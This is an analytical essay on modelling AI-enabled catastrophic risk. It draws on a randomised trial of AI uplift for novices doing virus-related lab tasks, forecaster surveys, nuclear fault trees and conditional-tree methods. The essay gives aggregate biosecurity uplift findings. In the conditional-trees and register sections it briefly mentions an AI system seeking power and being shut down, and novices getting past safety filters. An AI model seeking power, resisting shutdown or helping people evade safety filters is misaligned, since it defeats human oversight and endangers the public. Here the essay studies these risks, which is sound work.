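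The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that model making a virus: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

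In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict how many people in an experiment would complete all three tasks with and without AI. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
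| Median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts were too high for both groups, but the error was more serious for the group with AI. If the true success rate without AI were 12%, five or fewer successes among 76 people would occur about 9% of the time, so the median forecast for this group could still be right. If the true rate with AI were 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur about once in a million trials. A modeller who had used the forecasters' medians would therefore have to lower the probability of success with AI.

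But the trial can't show that the arrow should be removed. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the others. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the trial's five tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they fitted a model that pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval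 from 0.74 to 2.62.

### A missing node between knowledge and skill

AI models help novices much more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such problems as those with only the internet. A modeller who represented all biological ability with one node might apply that ratio to laboratory work. Multiplying the 6.6% laboratory success rate without AI by 4.16 gives 27%, which matches the median forecast but is about five times the actual rate with AI.

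The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their ratios aren't strictly comparable, but they are still a good reason to give knowledge and laboratory skill separate nodes. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't.

The causal model may be missing a second node, the user's skill at asking questions and spotting mistakes. The effect of an AI model's ability would then depend on that skill. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not using the models' full ability. In the laboratory, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues think novices may not have known enough to notice. Using the models more did not predict success at keeping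 cells alive, the only task with enough successes for this analysis.

### Why the trial does not settle the matter for later models

In a Bayesian network, the node for laboratory success needs a row of probabilities for each level of AI capability. The trial measured the row for models available in the summer of 2025. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so nobody can assume that the later rows match this one. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, especially for models connected to specialised biology tools or automated laboratory equipment.

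The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and users might also get more out of it with daily practice. The trial included only novices, so it didn't measure how much AI would help trained biologists, who are closer to being able to make a virus.

The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways. The laboratory was already equipped, and participants did not have to obtain the materials or combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. A modeller should therefore treat success in the trial as one step towards making a virus, and give the remaining steps their own nodes.

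### From laboratory skill to an outbreak

The next part of the graph, from novices' skill to a large outbreak, is much harder to test. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. After learning the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The new median was 0.2%.

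The forecasters also said how they would respond to a similar trial with newer AI models. If 5% of the AI group again succeeded, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.3%. It would be 0.7% if 25% succeeded and 1.3% if half did. They therefore expected that making novices five times as successful would roughly double the risk.

These three points lie close to a straight line, which allows a rough extreme-conditions test. Each extra percentage point of novice success adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk, and extending the line to zero novice success leaves a risk of about 0.2%. That makes sense, because trained biologists could still cause an outbreak and laboratories could still have accidents. A graph in which every route to an outbreak involved novices would give a risk of zero.

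The forecasters' answers show that their beliefs are reasonably consistent, but not how skill actually leads to outbreaks. The forecasters had also just overestimated an effect that researchers could measure. They expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. AI models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so these figures could be too low.

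### Fault trees and reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers have had decades to compare their models with real accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Fault trees show how each of those systems could fail.

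The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1979, after American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years, about half the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island. The chance of a melt by then would have been about 2.5% at the study's rate and 22% at ten times that rate. The accident was therefore moderate evidence that the estimate was too low, although one event isn't enough to show by how much.

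The details of the accident are more useful for judging the model's structure. The accident began with a minor fault, after which a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important, but it mostly covered operators failing to do something necessary. The operators at Three Mile Island instead misread the situation and cut back an emergency cooling system that was working. A fault tree that covers only whether the equipment starts has no branch for operators cutting it back afterwards. The model was more accurate about the consequences. The study predicted that most core melts would harm few people, and the building around the reactor kept in most of the radioactive material.

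Shared causes were the other important gap. In March 1975, months before the final version of the study appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables that served several safety systems. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The study had judged earthquakes a minor source of risk and analysed reactors one at a time. It covered American plants, so Fukushima doesn't test its numbers directly, but the accident shows that a model with this structure can miss risks from shared causes.

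Even a rare shared cause can account for most of the cases in which two backups fail together. Suppose each of two backup generators fails to start once in 100 power cuts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 power cuts. If a flood also disables both generators in one of every 1,000 power cuts, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. Better data on how often a single generator fails would not reveal that a model had left out the flood.

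### Biological anchors and the speed of progress

A forecast of AI progress can fail because of its inputs, its structure or both. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the computation needed for training from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. The model then combined falling hardware prices, growing budgets and more efficient algorithms to estimate when the training would become affordable. Its median estimate was around 2050.

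Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, which turned out to be far too slow. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000. Even halving every 14 months reduces it by a factor of about 380. Correcting this input would bring the forecast date much closer without changing any of the model's arrows.

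The model's structure also lacked a feedback loop in which useful AI systems attract more investment and speed up research. In 2022 this omission was one of Cotra's reasons for moving her median forecast to about 2040. Measuring algorithmic efficiency more accurately would not have revealed the missing loop. That input was easier to check because researchers could measure it decades before the forecast date. Finding one bad input doesn't show that it explains the whole error.

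### Choosing early events with conditional trees

A modeller who can't test the whole model can look for early events that would provide the most evidence about it. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues present a method they developed at the Forecasting Research Institute for finding such events. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would greatly raise that probability if they did. The person chose the best one, re-estimated the risk assuming it had happened, and repeated the process for later dates.

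The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, and the researchers used these and other ratings to choose the questions for a longer survey.

To measure how informative a question is, let U be the final outcome, here extinction, and c the early event. If a forecaster's probability for U moves from p to q, the size of the change is

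D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average change over both possible answers:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

McCaslin and colleagues divide this by its largest possible value, which the forecaster would get by learning for certain whether U happens. The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about U that the question is expected to remove.

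Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would raise this to 15% if it happened and lower it to 2.5% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would remove, on average, about 10% of the forecaster's uncertainty about catastrophe. A more dramatic event would raise the risk to 50% but has only a 0.5% chance of happening, so learning whether it happened would remove only about 2% on average. The interviewers noticed that people tend to think of dramatic events first.

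The next table shows how the superforecasters rated some of the questions. The last two were among the most popular questions about AI on public forecasting platforms.

| Event | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| By 2050, AI systems unintentionally kill more than a million people and the response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 6.3% |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.6% |
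| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 1.6% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI | 0.28% |
| An AI system passes a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030 | 0.27% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The interviews had an advantage because the platforms weren't trying to find informative questions, but the difference is still large.

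The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable, and none of the differences between them were statistically significant. The question in the second row has a high average mostly because of one superforecaster. This person thought the event had only a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise the risk from 0.1% to 10%, so the question removed 25% of their uncertainty.

### What an early event says about the structure

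The arrows in a conditional tree, like those in the MTAIR map, need not be causal, and the interviewers did not ask whether they were. For example, experts who were worried about AI said they would raise their risk estimate if developers had to shut down a power-seeking system. The shutdown would be a sign of danger, but preventing the shutdown would make things worse.

The same event can move two groups' risk estimates in opposite directions. If nobody has built an aligned system with human-level general abilities by 2070, the worried experts would multiply their risk estimate by 1.5 on average, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this condition to mean that nobody had built any such system, aligned or not. The two groups seem to disagree about the model's structure, and asking them only for a total risk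 would not have shown why they differ.

Early events can also shift weight between rival models. If the 5% and 77% models have equal weights and give an early event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 respectively, the average risk rises from 41% to 59% if the event happens and falls to 29% if it doesn't. McCaslin and colleagues describe a related measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much a question is expected to narrow the disagreement between two people. A modeller comparing structures may find this measure more useful than the change in either person's estimate.

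A warning event can both raise and lower the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as more than 10% of people dying within five years, at 10% if AI advances rapidly by 2030. Some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before the death toll reached that level. A serious accident would then raise the estimate by providing evidence that AI is dangerous, and lower it by leading to better protection. The graph needs a separate path for each effect, because a single estimate of how the accident would change the risk can't show how strong each one is.

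Interviews and surveys on this scale take a lot of work, so researchers have tried using AI to find informative questions. *CruxBench* (2026) tests AI models on this task by measuring how far forecasts on a platform moved once the answers to the models' questions were known. This is a stricter test than asking people how much they would change their minds, though other news might have moved the forecasts at the same time.

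*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) found that language models do worse than a random ordering when asked which questions matter most to their own conclusions. The paper proposes having a model reason about the same decision many times, then comparing the attempts to find the questions on which the conclusion depends. A modeller could similarly collect many separate forecasts and look for the assumptions that distinguish the high ones from the low ones.

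### A register of assumptions

Any of these results can go out of date. The workshop participants proposed tracking each assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence, which would produce a register with one row for every arrow. Each row can also name the event that would make the modeller reconsider that assumption. Jackson and colleagues list four plausible triggers: the release of a much more capable AI model, a documented new kind of attack, the results of a new capability evaluation, and the failure of a core assumption.

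For the graph of biological attacks, part of the register might look like this.

| Arrow | Evidence | Confidence | Event that would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability → novices' laboratory success | One randomised trial with models from mid-2025 | Low for current models | The release of a much more capable model, or a new trial |
| Novices' laboratory success → a large outbreak | Forecasters' conditional estimates | Low | A documented attempt by a novice to make a dangerous virus |
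| Safety filters → the help novices get from AI | None from the trial, which used models without these filters | Low | An evaluation in which novices get past the filters |
| No arrow from AI help to the wish to attack | None, so this is an assumption | Low | A documented case in which an AI system encouraged an attack |

Without the last row, nobody would know which news should lead the modeller to add the missing arrow.

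A reopened row may not need to change, so the modeller should decide in advance what result would justify changing it. Otherwise, they could dismiss an unwelcome result as bad luck. Suppose researchers repeat the trial with 77 people in the AI group, and the modeller has written in the register that the probability of success should be raised if at least 12 of them complete all three tasks. The chance of reaching 12 is less than 1% if the true success rate is 7%, as the forecasters expected for 2026, and 98% if it has risen to 25%.

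Somebody also has to watch for the triggers, and Jackson and colleagues suggest doing so with incident databases, threat intelligence and records of how people use AI models. AI companies hold many of those usage records, so an outside modeller may not learn that an assumption has failed.

A comparison group without AI may also become harder to find. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, researchers will have less information about what people can do without it, and may have to recruit participants and block their access, as Hong and colleagues did. No single event reveals some changes, such as novices gradually getting better at using AI, so a yearly check is useful alongside the triggers.
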